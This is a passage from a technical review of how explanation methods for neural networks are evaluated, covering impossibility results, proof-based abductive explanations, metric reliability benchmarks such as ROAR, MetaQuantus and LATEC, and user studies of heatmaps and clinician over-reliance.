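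They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising the feature increased the output and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but on images every method was close to guessing. The experiments are some evidence that the theorem matters in practice, although the networks were fairly small.

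The result does not rule out all explanations. Every method in the study gives the right answer for a linear network, and the plain gradient reliably describes sufficiently small changes. A user with a specific question can also run the network repeatedly and look at the answers. Suppose the question is whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. Testing n random values never gives a false alarm and finds a real effect with a probability of:

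sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature, and a 1% change in the output, five runs give a probability of 92%. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau's team needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't cover every pixel of an image. The user must also know a value for L. Still, the method resembles conventional testing more than explanation, since it starts from a stated question and checks the network's behaviour directly.

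Other theorems concern the form of the explanation. One score per feature can fail to describe even a simple function. If the output is the product of two inputs that both equal 1, removing either input lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. To match these changes, the two scores would each have to equal 1 and also add up to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar limit for functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

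*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves that no single explanation that simplifies a model can stay faithful for every distribution of data. A simplification must be wrong for some inputs, and a new distribution can make those inputs more common. This matters for certification because a developer might test an explanation mostly on summer photographs and find it faithful, but its errors could become frequent in winter even though the network hasn't changed.

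### Explanations with a proof

The stricter methods that Kwiatkowska and Zhang contrast with heuristic ones use no importance scores. Their result, a set of features that guarantees the network's answer, is an abductive explanation. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define it for an input x, a set Ω of allowed variations of x, and a property P that the output should have. A set S of features is an explanation if:

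for every x′ in Ω, if x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, then f(x′) has property P

P usually means that the network gives the same answer as before. Take the pedestrian network f = 3a + 2b + 0c + 1d from the section on single outputs, with all inputs at 1, and suppose it reports a pedestrian when f is at least 3. Inputs that aren't fixed may take any value from 0 to 1. Fixing the head, a, is sufficient, because f then can't fall below 3. Fixing both the legs, b, and the pavement, d, is also sufficient, since 2 + 1 = 3, but fixing only one of them is not.

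Both explanations are minimal, meaning that no feature can be left out, but only "head" is the smallest possible. The lamp post, c, appears in neither, so this approach avoids the worst errors of the lamp-post attribution, but it doesn't remove suppressors. In the daylight example, when the brightness is 1 and the light sensor reads 0, a proof needs both inputs, because a reading of 2 would reverse the answer.

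Software can find a minimal explanation by starting with every feature fixed and releasing them one by one. After each release, a program called a verifier checks whether any allowed input now changes the answer. If one does, the software fixes the feature again. The result depends on the order. Releasing the head first leads to "legs and pavement", while releasing the pavement first and the legs before the head leads to "head". The software can't test each feature separately and release all that pass, because the head and the legs would each pass, but releasing both lets f fall to 1.

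Each check is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it quickly for every network. Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. It can take exponentially many checks in the worst case, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*

Much less computation is needed for networks that add up a separate function of each feature, but such networks can't represent interactions between features. Refaeli and colleagues proved that the problem becomes hard again even if each part of the sum combines only a small, fixed number of features. They recover much of the speed by requiring an explanation to hold even when a feature takes different values in different parts of the sum at the same time. Suppose one value gives two parts −2 and 3, and another gives them 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, but the stricter condition also covers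 −2 and −2, which total −4. It can therefore reject a valid explanation, though it never accepts an invalid one.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with a smaller, simplified version of the network and adds detail until the explanation is minimal for the original network. It still describes scalability as a major challenge.

Boumazouza and colleagues, who include researchers at Airbus, handled some of the largest networks so far by calculating safe limits on the outputs instead of exact values. This lets the software drop many features from an explanation at once, though it may keep some unnecessarily. On a small traffic-sign network, it produced explanations averaging 322 features in 7.4 seconds, while an earlier exact method took 185 seconds and kept 338 features.

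The team then tried a deeper network for small colour photographs of 1,024 pixels. Its layer sizes imply somewhat more than 100,000 weights. Each pixel could change by at most 2 of 255 brightness steps. The exact method ran out of time or memory, while the new method's main search took about 32 minutes per image and released 476 pixels on average. The team reports that the complete procedure released only 241 on average, which leaves 783 pixels, about three quarters of the image, in the explanation. A person would learn little from an explanation that large.

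Checking a single property is feasible for much larger networks, but an explanation needs many such checks. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports experiments on image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, though its verifier did not settle every case.

Proofs can cover bigger vision models if they start from the activations inside the network. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) finds minimal sets of concepts, represented by neurons in one layer, that are sufficient for the network's answer. The guarantee requires that layer to be linear and its inputs to be bounded, and it doesn't establish what the neurons mean.

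### A sufficient explanation and a requirement

A valid proof of sufficiency means that faithfulness doesn't have to be estimated, but the guarantee can be almost uninformative if the allowed variations are small. For example, if each input of the pedestrian network may change by only 0.1, f can't fall below 5.4, so no feature needs to be fixed and the explanation is the empty set.

The proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is right. Suppose training had produced f = 1a + 2b + 0c + 3d, again with a threshold of 3. Then "pavement" would be the smallest sufficient explanation. The proof would be correct, and it would reveal a dangerous flaw, because the network would report a pedestrian on any clearly visible pavement, even an empty one. Smaller explanations are usually considered better, but a small explanation doesn't show that the network is safe.

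A proof that a network meets a requirement has a different form, which Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe with a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. Every input that satisfies the precondition must lead to an output that satisfies the postcondition. If a network receives the distance to the vehicle ahead as a number, the 50-metre rule fits this form directly, with a distance below 50 metres as the precondition and a request for braking as the postcondition. The proof would cover all such inputs, not just variations of one example. For a camera image, the precondition would again be far harder to write.

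Abductive explanations still come closer to using requirements than most of the metrics described so far, because an engineer could derive the property P from a requirement. If the network's output for the original image violates P, no set of fixed pixels can guarantee P, so no explanation exists and the method exposes the failure. If the output satisfies P, the explanation lists pixels whose values guarantee P, but it doesn't identify the weights or neurons that fulfil the requirement.

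## Experiments that test the metrics themselves

People usually check a measuring instrument by measuring something whose value they already know. This is hard for explanation metrics, because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a large network. Some researchers have therefore built known-answer tests, in which they know all or part of the correct explanation in advance. Others have compared metrics with one another, since two metrics for the same property should agree.

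### Scrambling the weights

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network loses that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how closely the new heatmaps resembled the originals. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

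The heatmaps from plain gradients changed, and so did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights regions according to the activity of a late layer. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back to the pixels, still produced much the same outlines. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produces similar pictures. This result is a reason not to judge heatmaps by eye, because the outline of an object looks convincing to people.

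Quantus includes the test as a metric, in which low similarity after scrambling counts as a good score. Explanations that are just new random noise each time therefore score very well, so passing the test proves little.

Failing the test also proves less than it first seemed to. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) lists four groups of researchers who found other factors that influence the result. One is that many methods multiply by the input. The pedestrian network has weights (3, 2, 0, 1), and an image with a head and legs but no lamp post or pavement gives it the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0). Multiplying each weight by its input gives the attribution (3, 2, 0, 0). If the scrambled weights are (2, 3, 3, 2), the attribution becomes (2, 3, 0, 0). The correlation between the two attributions is 0.85, although the correlation between the two sets of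 weights is −0.45. The method appears to fail, but both attributions are correct, because an input of zero contributes nothing whatever its weight.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) added in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that scrambling only the later layers leaves the earlier ones working. Strongly active parts of the network tend to stay influential, so a good heatmap should change only partly. They also showed that uninformative heatmaps easily score well on the randomization test, and concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. It can still give a developer a reason to distrust a method whose heatmaps stay the same when the whole network is random.

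### Deleting pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) introduced ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a procedure designed to stop unnatural images from distorting deletion tests. ROAR computes a heatmap for every image, deletes the pixels with the highest attributions, and trains a new network of the same design on the altered images. Because the new network was trained with the deletions, a large loss of accuracy means the deleted pixels contained information that the remaining ones lack.

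Networks retrained on photographs with 90% of the pixels removed at random still classified more than half of the test images correctly, which showed that the images were highly redundant. Several popular methods, including integrated gradients, were no better than random selection at finding the pixels that mattered. Some variants that average over many noisy copies of the image did much better. Klein and colleagues later used other metrics to test whether this averaging helps and found no substantial improvement in faithfulness.

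*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) leaves ROAR out of its experiments because ROAR needs a great deal of computing power and scores an explanation method as a whole, not individual heatmaps.

A more serious problem for certification is that ROAR tests a different network from the one that will drive the car. Suppose the original network recognises pedestrians only by their heads, although legs would serve equally well. A correct explanation highlights the heads. ROAR then deletes every head from the images and trains a new network on them. The new network learns to use the legs and remains just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. ROAR measures which pixels contain information that is hard to replace, which matters to someone collecting data but is not the same as faithfulness.

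The deletions can also give away the answer. If software blacks out every pedestrian, the black hole has the shape of a pedestrian, and a retrained network can learn to recognise the shape. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* with a successor called ROAD ("remove and debias"). It fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise:

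new value = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours) + noise

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 120 and the diagonal ones 60, the new value is 80 + 20 = 100, before noise is added. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the software solves the equations for all of them together. The hole becomes much harder to see, so ROAD needs no retraining, which saves up to 99% of the computation. ROAD also made the results more consistent between two versions of the test, one that deletes the most important pixels first and one that deletes the least important first. Filling in pixels is still a choice of baseline, so the earlier findings about baselines apply to it.

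### Images with a known cause

Researchers can also construct images so that they know what the network should rely on. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs into unrelated scenes. They trained one network on these images to identify the object and another to identify the scene. The object's pixels should matter more to the first network than to the second, so a heatmap method that gives them equal importance in both is wrong.

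*CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2022) uses computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. A network answers questions about each scene, such as what colour a particular object is. The drawing software records which pixels belong to that object, so the share of importance that an explanation assigns to those pixels can serve as its score.

Both tests have the same weakness as localisation metrics, because the network may not use what it ought to use. Hedström and colleagues make this point about synthetic data in general, and argue that only perfect knowledge of the model can provide a true answer. A network might use the background to correct for the lighting, as in the suppressor example, and a faithful heatmap would then score lower for including the background.

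Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2025) avoided this problem in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* by using a decision tree instead of a neural network. A decision tree reaches its answer through a readable series of yes-or-no questions, so they could write down the correct explanation exactly. They then tested faithfulness metrics on these correct explanations in two experiments with 52,000 synthetic images each. None of the metrics gave the explanations a perfect score, and the best was off by 30%. The team concluded that current metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

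This is the most direct test of the metrics described here, because the explanations were known to be right and the scores were still wrong. Its weakness is that a tree behaves differently from a deep network. A tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold and otherwise stays the same, which may make trees an unusually hard test for metrics that assume the output falls in proportion to an attribution. Tomsett and colleagues had tried a similar test with images generated by rules, but they could obtain correct heatmaps only for very simple models, and the results did not predict what happened with more complex ones.

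A less demanding control tests whether a metric can distinguish a serious explanation from a random one. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022) did this for text classifiers in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, and found that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other metrics. This is evidence in favour of these two metrics, but a developer rarely has to choose between a serious explanation and a random one, and it is harder to recognise an explanation that is plausible but wrong.

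### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, such as a watermark that appears only on photographs of pedestrians. Researchers can plant a shortcut, then confirm that the network depends on it by checking that accuracy falls when they remove it. An explanation should then reveal the shortcut.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data of dog-breed classifiers. Some classifiers were trained on pictures in which each breed had its own type of background, and heatmaps could reveal that they relied on the background. Heatmaps did not help to diagnose wrong labels in the training data.

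The team also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling such classifiers and to say whether they would recommend each model. The participants saw the models' answers along with heatmaps. They failed to identify the defective models from the heatmaps and relied mainly on whether the answers were right. Checking the answers is a poor way to find a shortcut, which is dangerous because the model still answers correctly during testing.

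In that experiment, the researchers knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case, where the person reading the explanation doesn't know what the shortcut is. They tested attributions and two other kinds of explanation, one based on human concepts and one that lists the most influential training examples. All three were ineffective in this case, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attributions also suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not.

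An experiment with a planted shortcut, such as a watermark, can firmly establish whether an explanation method highlights that feature, but it doesn't test the rest of the heatmap. A localisation score measured on the watermark can therefore show only that the method finds watermarks. These experiments give the least reason for confidence about shortcuts that nobody planted, which would worry an assessor more.

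### Borrowing tests from psychology

Without a known correct answer, researchers can't establish that a metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. They can still check whether it is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. Reliability is necessary for validity but doesn't guarantee it.

Tomsett and colleagues took their methods from psychology, where researchers check whether different examiners give the same person similar marks. They treated each image as an examiner that ranks several explanation methods. A classifier of small photographs, with an accuracy of 86%, supplied the outputs to be explained. The team applied four heatmap methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images and scored them in three ways:

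- deleting the pixels with the highest attributions first, which should change the output a lot;
- deleting the pixels with the lowest attributions first, which should change it little;
- correlating each pixel's attribution with the effect of deleting that pixel alone.

They repeated everything with two baselines, the average colour and a random colour.

The consistency of the images is summarised by Krippendorff's alpha:

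α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, a method that was easy to rank. For the pixel-by-pixel correlation without the edge detector, alpha was between 0.04 and 0.09. Average scores are therefore of little help to someone investigating a particular missed pedestrian, who needs to know which method will give the better heatmap for that image.

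Two versions of the deletion test also ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. When the features with the highest attributions were deleted first, the best method was either SHAP or the gradient multiplied by the input, depending on the baseline. When those with the lowest were deleted first, the gradient multiplied by the input came last, and the top two were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

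The team found two likely causes. An edge detector gives low importance to large patches of plain colour, and replacing such a patch with the average colour removes little information. The two methods that did badly give some pixels negative attributions, meaning that those pixels supposedly count against the network's answer. The test deleted these pixels first, but the network was already more than 99% confident about 59% of the images, so its confidence could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80%, both methods did better than random deletion.

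Tomsett's team tested one network on one dataset and presented the results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. They advised developers to repeat the checks on their own networks.

### Testing a metric with small and large disturbances

Hedström and colleagues built MetaQuantus, a tool that measures how reliable an explanation metric is. It disturbs either the input image or the network's weights. After a small disturbance, which leaves the network's answer the same, the metric's scores should stay similar and rank explanation methods in the same order. After a large one, which changes the answer, the scores should be clearly different and usually worse. MetaQuantus rates how well the metric meets each of these four expectations, from 0 to 1, and averages the ratings.

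None of the ten metrics tested on a standard collection of photographs scored close to 1. Averaged over both kinds of disturbance, pixel flipping (a form of deletion) and the randomisation test each scored 0.70. The pointing game scored 0.54 and faithfulness correlation 0.48.

The component scores are more informative than their average. After a small disturbance, faithfulness correlation gave an explanation method the same rank as before in only about 34% of cases, and ranking the three methods at random would give 33%. Pixel flipping kept the same rank in about 71% of cases. After a large disturbance, the pointing game's score fell in only 3% to 20% of cases, partly because it records only a hit or a miss and so often can't fall further.

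The overall score should be interpreted with care. MetaQuantus uses the p-value of a statistical test to measure how similar scores are after a small disturbance. When two sets of scores differ only by chance, p-values average about 0.5, and most of the metrics got roughly that. Even a very good metric would therefore be unlikely to reach an overall score of 1.

The expectation that scores should get worse is also doubtful. Suppose scrambling turns the pedestrian network into f = 0a + 1b + 3c + 2d. A good method gives the attribution (0, 1, 3, 2), which is perfectly faithful to the scrambled network. A correct faithfulness metric should give this attribution the highest score, but that would count against the metric in MetaQuantus. MetaQuantus's results on small disturbances are easier to trust.

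### The LATEC benchmark

In 2024, Klein and colleagues published a far larger comparison, the LATEC benchmark. It uses 20 metrics, of which 11 measure faithfulness, 6 robustness and 3 complexity. Its nine datasets are split equally among flat images, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. The team used three network designs for each kind of data. Some explanation methods work only with certain designs or data, which leaves 378 combinations of method, network and dataset. Scoring each combination on every metric gives 7,560 results.

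The team tested whether the metrics for one property ranked a method more consistently than random numbers would. On images, the metrics usually passed this test for three methods, including Kernel SHAP. For four others, including occlusion and the gradient multiplied by the input, they passed in only about 27% of cases, compared with the 10% or so expected by chance. Changing the network or dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

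The table shows how five methods rank on images according to seven of the faithfulness metrics, where 1 is the best of 17. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the inputs by working backwards through the layers. Raw attention and LRP attention are based on the weights that a transformer, a common type of network, uses to combine parts of its input. Expected gradients and DeepLIFT SHAP estimate SHAP values quickly.

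| Metric | LRP attention | LRP | Expected gradients | DeepLIFT SHAP | Raw attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 1 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 15 | 8 | 4 | 13 |
| ROAD | 1 | 16 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| Insertion | 4 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Monotonicity correlation | 10 | 13 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Infidelity | 6 | 15 | 11 | 12 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 17 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 14 |

All seven metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness, but each of the five methods ranks first on at least one of them. LRP attention ranks first on three metrics and last on sufficiency. LRP ranks first on sufficiency but 13th or lower on the other six. Sufficiency here means that inputs with similar explanations get the same answer, which is another case of one name being used for two formulas. Ranks can exaggerate small differences in score, and the disagreement was worst for the attention methods,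 which the team could test only on transformers.

Klein's team recommends ranking methods on many metrics and reporting both the average rank and how much the ranks vary. Expected gradients did consistently well on faithfulness and robustness under this procedure. None of the 18 earlier studies the team reviewed had included that method, and their findings on Grad-CAM were contradictory.

Averaging metrics reduces the effect of a single outlying metric, but not of an error that several metrics share. The three complexity metrics agreed almost completely on images, but they all have the flaw described earlier of treating each pixel separately.

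### Newer comparisons

In 2026, Saifullah and colleagues found more agreement between metrics than the earlier studies had. They applied 17 metrics to four document-reading models and eight datasets, and calculated how strongly the metrics' rankings of explanation methods correlated. Five faithfulness metrics correlated strongly with one another: two based on deletion curves, faithfulness correlation, the similar faithfulness estimate, and sufficiency. A sixth, sensitivity-n, correlated moderately with them, at about 0.5 to 0.65.

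Infidelity and monotonicity showed no correlation with the other faithfulness metrics. For infidelity, this fits the nearly identical scores mentioned earlier. Monotonicity is a pass-or-fail test of whether the output moves steadily in one direction as features change, and a single small reversal is enough to fail. Nearly every explanation failed, so the test gave little basis for ranking them.

Among the complexity metrics, entropy, sparseness and a third score calculated directly from the attribution correlated with one another at about 0.54 to 0.66. A fourth, effective complexity, was nearly uncorrelated with them. It also depends on how the network responds when features are removed, so it arguably measures something else.

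The agreement on faithfulness is encouraging, but nearly all the agreeing metrics remove features and measure the change in output, using the same baselines and the same grouping of pixels and words. If the baseline distorts one metric's results, it probably distorts the others' in the same way. Occlusion, the method ranked most faithful, also works by removing features and measuring the change in output.

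Two of the three methods that did best overall also gave opposite results about what a model relied on. On one collection of scanned documents, raw attention indicated that the model relied mostly on the page image, which supplied up to 80% of the most important features, while integrated gradients indicated that it relied mostly on the text.

Pereira and colleagues found a clear example of a metric that resembles the method it scores. They tested three methods on 32 tabular datasets. The figures below are averages for models with a moderately good F1-score (a measure of accuracy) of 70 to 75%, on examples that all the models classified correctly.

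| Metric | Good score | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | High | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity | Low | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity | Low | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Maximum sensitivity | Low | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and uses the change in the output as the attribution. The faithfulness estimate also replaces features, then correlates the change in the output with the attribution, so when it scores feature ablation it largely compares a measurement with itself. Selectivity, which removes features cumulatively, shows almost no difference between the three methods.

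The network described earlier outputs the larger of its head and leg inputs, plus half its pavement input. When all inputs are 1, the head and legs supply two thirds of the output, but removing either one alone changes nothing. Feature ablation therefore assigns all the importance to the pavement and none to the head or legs. If the faithfulness estimate also removes one feature at a time, it measures the same changes, and the correlation is a perfect 1.

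The two robustness metrics in the table also rank different methods first, feature ablation on average and LIME in the worst case. This contradiction is easier to accept, because a method can be steady for most small changes to the input and occasionally fail badly. A safety engineer would normally care more about the occasional failure.

Faithfulness tests also disagree about explanations written in ordinary language. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two such tests to the explanations that four language models gave for their answers to commonsense questions. The tests gave opposite verdicts on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model. The average was 48%, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

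### Which disagreements matter

Metrics of different properties need not agree. In LATEC, expected gradients did well on faithfulness and robustness but came last of 17 methods on all three complexity metrics for images. These results are compatible, because a faithful explanation of a network that uses many pixels has to be complicated. Disagreement is a problem when metrics that nominally measure the same property rank the same explanations differently.

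Shanklin and colleagues defend even some of these. They think metrics disagree mostly because the metrics test different claims about the network. Disagreement could also arise because people have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or because the metrics test the same claim with different amounts of error. Better measurement would remove only the disagreement caused by error. The example behind Shanklin and colleagues' proof shows how three metrics can each favour a different explanation.

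A network has four inputs and an output of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. We compare three explanations, and calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness from only the two inputs that each explanation ranks highest.

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
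| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three explanations scores best on one of the measurements, and all the measurements are correct. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature. The second gives the pair of features that best preserves the output when the network receives only that pair, and the third gives the pair whose removal damages the output most. Readers can't tell from a heatmap alone which of these it shows.

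This defence is convincing where the claims really differ. It is less convincing for the pixel-by-pixel correlation in Tomsett's experiment, which ranked methods almost at random from one image to the next, or for faithfulness correlation in MetaQuantus, where a little noise was enough to change the rankings. It is also weak when only the baseline changes and the developer had no reason to choose one baseline over another.

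The choice of claim can have practical consequences, as Shanklin's team shows with notices of refused credit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Overdue payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that divides joint effects equally. It would give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons would list the overdue payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

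A safety engineer who wants to know which single sensor fault could make a car miss a pedestrian needs to measure the effect of changing each input alone. A method that divides credit for the output fairly among all the inputs doesn't measure this, and could rank the critical sensor low.

In certification, a developer who is free to choose the metric can often choose which explanation method ranks first. In the LATEC results for images, each of the five methods in the table came first on at least one published faithfulness metric. The developer can also influence the result through the choice of baseline, the number of pixels deleted and the order of deletion. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer may stop checking once a good score supports their impression that the explanations are good.

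Tomsett's team recommended using several metrics and trying to understand why they differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise advises testing a method on varied metrics and reporting the disagreements. This makes selective reporting harder, but it can leave an assessor with contradictory scores and no way to weigh them. Shanklin's approach fills this gap because it justifies the metric by how the explanation will be used. An assessor could ask the developer to record that justification, the baseline and the other settings before anyone sees the scores.

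## Studies of whether explanations help people

EASA defines explainability by what it provides to people, so a faithful explanation that nobody can use is of little value to a certifier. An explanation might help an engineer find a fault, an operator decide whether to follow an output, or an investigator work out what went wrong. Researchers rarely test such uses. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that only 128 of 18,254 papers mentioning explainability or interpretability (0.7%) reported a study with human participants. Nauta and colleagues found that about a fifth did in a much narrower set of papers.

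Most existing studies use one of three designs. In a simulatability test, participants use explanations to predict a network's outputs. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the network's output, even when that output is wrong, because the aim is to understand the network. In an error-detection test, participants judge whether an output is correct. In the most realistic design, participants do a real task, such as diagnosing a patient, and researchers compare their decisions with and without explanations. Many researchers also ask participants how clear or trustworthy an explanation seems, but a favourable opinion doesn't show that someone can use the explanation.

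### Predicting what a network will answer

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a simulatability test with 1,150 crowd workers. Each person studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images, and went through this routine three times. Some people also saw heatmaps while they were learning. Nobody saw heatmaps during the tests, because a heatmap can give the answer away. The score of a heatmap method is:

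utility = accuracy of people who learned with heatmaps ÷ accuracy of people who learned without them

In the first task, the network distinguished huskies from wolves mainly by the background, such as snow or grass. The second task used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't easily tell apart. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the network often confused. In the husky and fox tasks, the network misclassified half the images, so participants could not do well just by naming the animal.

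| Heatmap method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control heatmap, made without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

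An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over learning without heatmaps. On the husky task, people who learned without heatmaps correctly predicted 62% of the network's answers on average, and people who learned with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 82%. No method helped on the fox task.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a network's output, but not which features of those parts matter. For the huskies, it was enough to know that the network relied on the background. The two kinds of fox look alike in the highlighted regions, and highlighting an ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape or colour mattered. By the same reasoning, a heatmap could show that a car's network relies on the pavement, but it would probably not explain why the network mistook a shop-window dummy for a pedestrian.

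### Recognising a wrong answer

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well 950 crowd workers could detect errors, in 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies covered two kinds of heatmap and two networks that justify an answer by comparing parts of the image with parts of training images. Many images showed bird species that laypeople can't identify, and the researchers usually hid the names of the answers so that participants had to use the explanations.

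In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right. With Grad-CAM on the bird images, they accepted 72% of correct answers and 67% of wrong ones. Across all methods and image collections, they accepted between 54% and 67% of wrong answers.

In a harder task, participants saw four possible answers, each with its explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right about the bird. When the network was wrong, which is when people most needed help, they chose correctly only 26% of the time, about the same as guessing.

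Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong answers. But their study had no comparison group without explanations, because people who saw neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the answers. The results firmly show that participants could not use the explanations to reject errors, but they do not show how much the explanations raised trust. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid numbers that the comparison-based networks use to reach their answers, so those networks may have done worse than they should have.

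Participants valued the explanations even though these didn't help them find errors. For high-risk uses such as driving, they wanted a model without explanations to be 10.9 percentage points more accurate, on average, before they would choose it over one with explanations.

### Do better scores mean more useful explanations?

Colin's team compared the usefulness of each heatmap method with its deletion score. The correlation was weak and possibly negative, and the least useful methods on the husky and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. Because deletion scores depend heavily on the baseline, this could mean either that faithful heatmaps are no more useful than unfaithful ones or that deletion failed to identify the faithful ones. In HIVE, three localisation metrics had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the network's answers.

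In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) studied explanations that describe a change to the input that would change the output. For example, a mushroom classified as poisonous would be classified as edible if it had a different smell. The researchers had 167 people rate 85 such explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Only one of seven automatic metrics correlated significantly with the overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.31, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. Several metrics correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms but positively for data on obesity. Combining the metrics usually predicted the ratings less well than guessing the average rating every time.

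The study used at most 30 explanations per dataset, so it could reliably detect only strong correlations. It also measured what people liked, which may differ from what helps them. Still, none of these three studies justifies using a metric in place of a test with users.

### Doctors and over-reliance

Most studies with professional users come from medicine. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 of them. The median study had only ten participants. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and improved decisions in 23 of 34.

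Higher trust is good only if the output is right. Over-reliance means following an output that one should have rejected. Only six of the 51 studies explicitly tested for such safety problems, for instance by deliberately including wrong outputs. Two found that explanations improved safety, two found that they reduced it, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two studies that found reduced safety, clinicians followed the AI in 86% of the cases where its output was deliberately wrong.

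*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports that about half of the physicians trusted false AI diagnoses, whatever the type of explanation. Heatmaps led to the most false diagnoses. The best combination, a box around the suspicious area with a written report, led to 32% false and 20% partly false diagnoses. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per type of explanation, so the ranking of explanation types is less certain than the finding that physicians often trusted false diagnoses.

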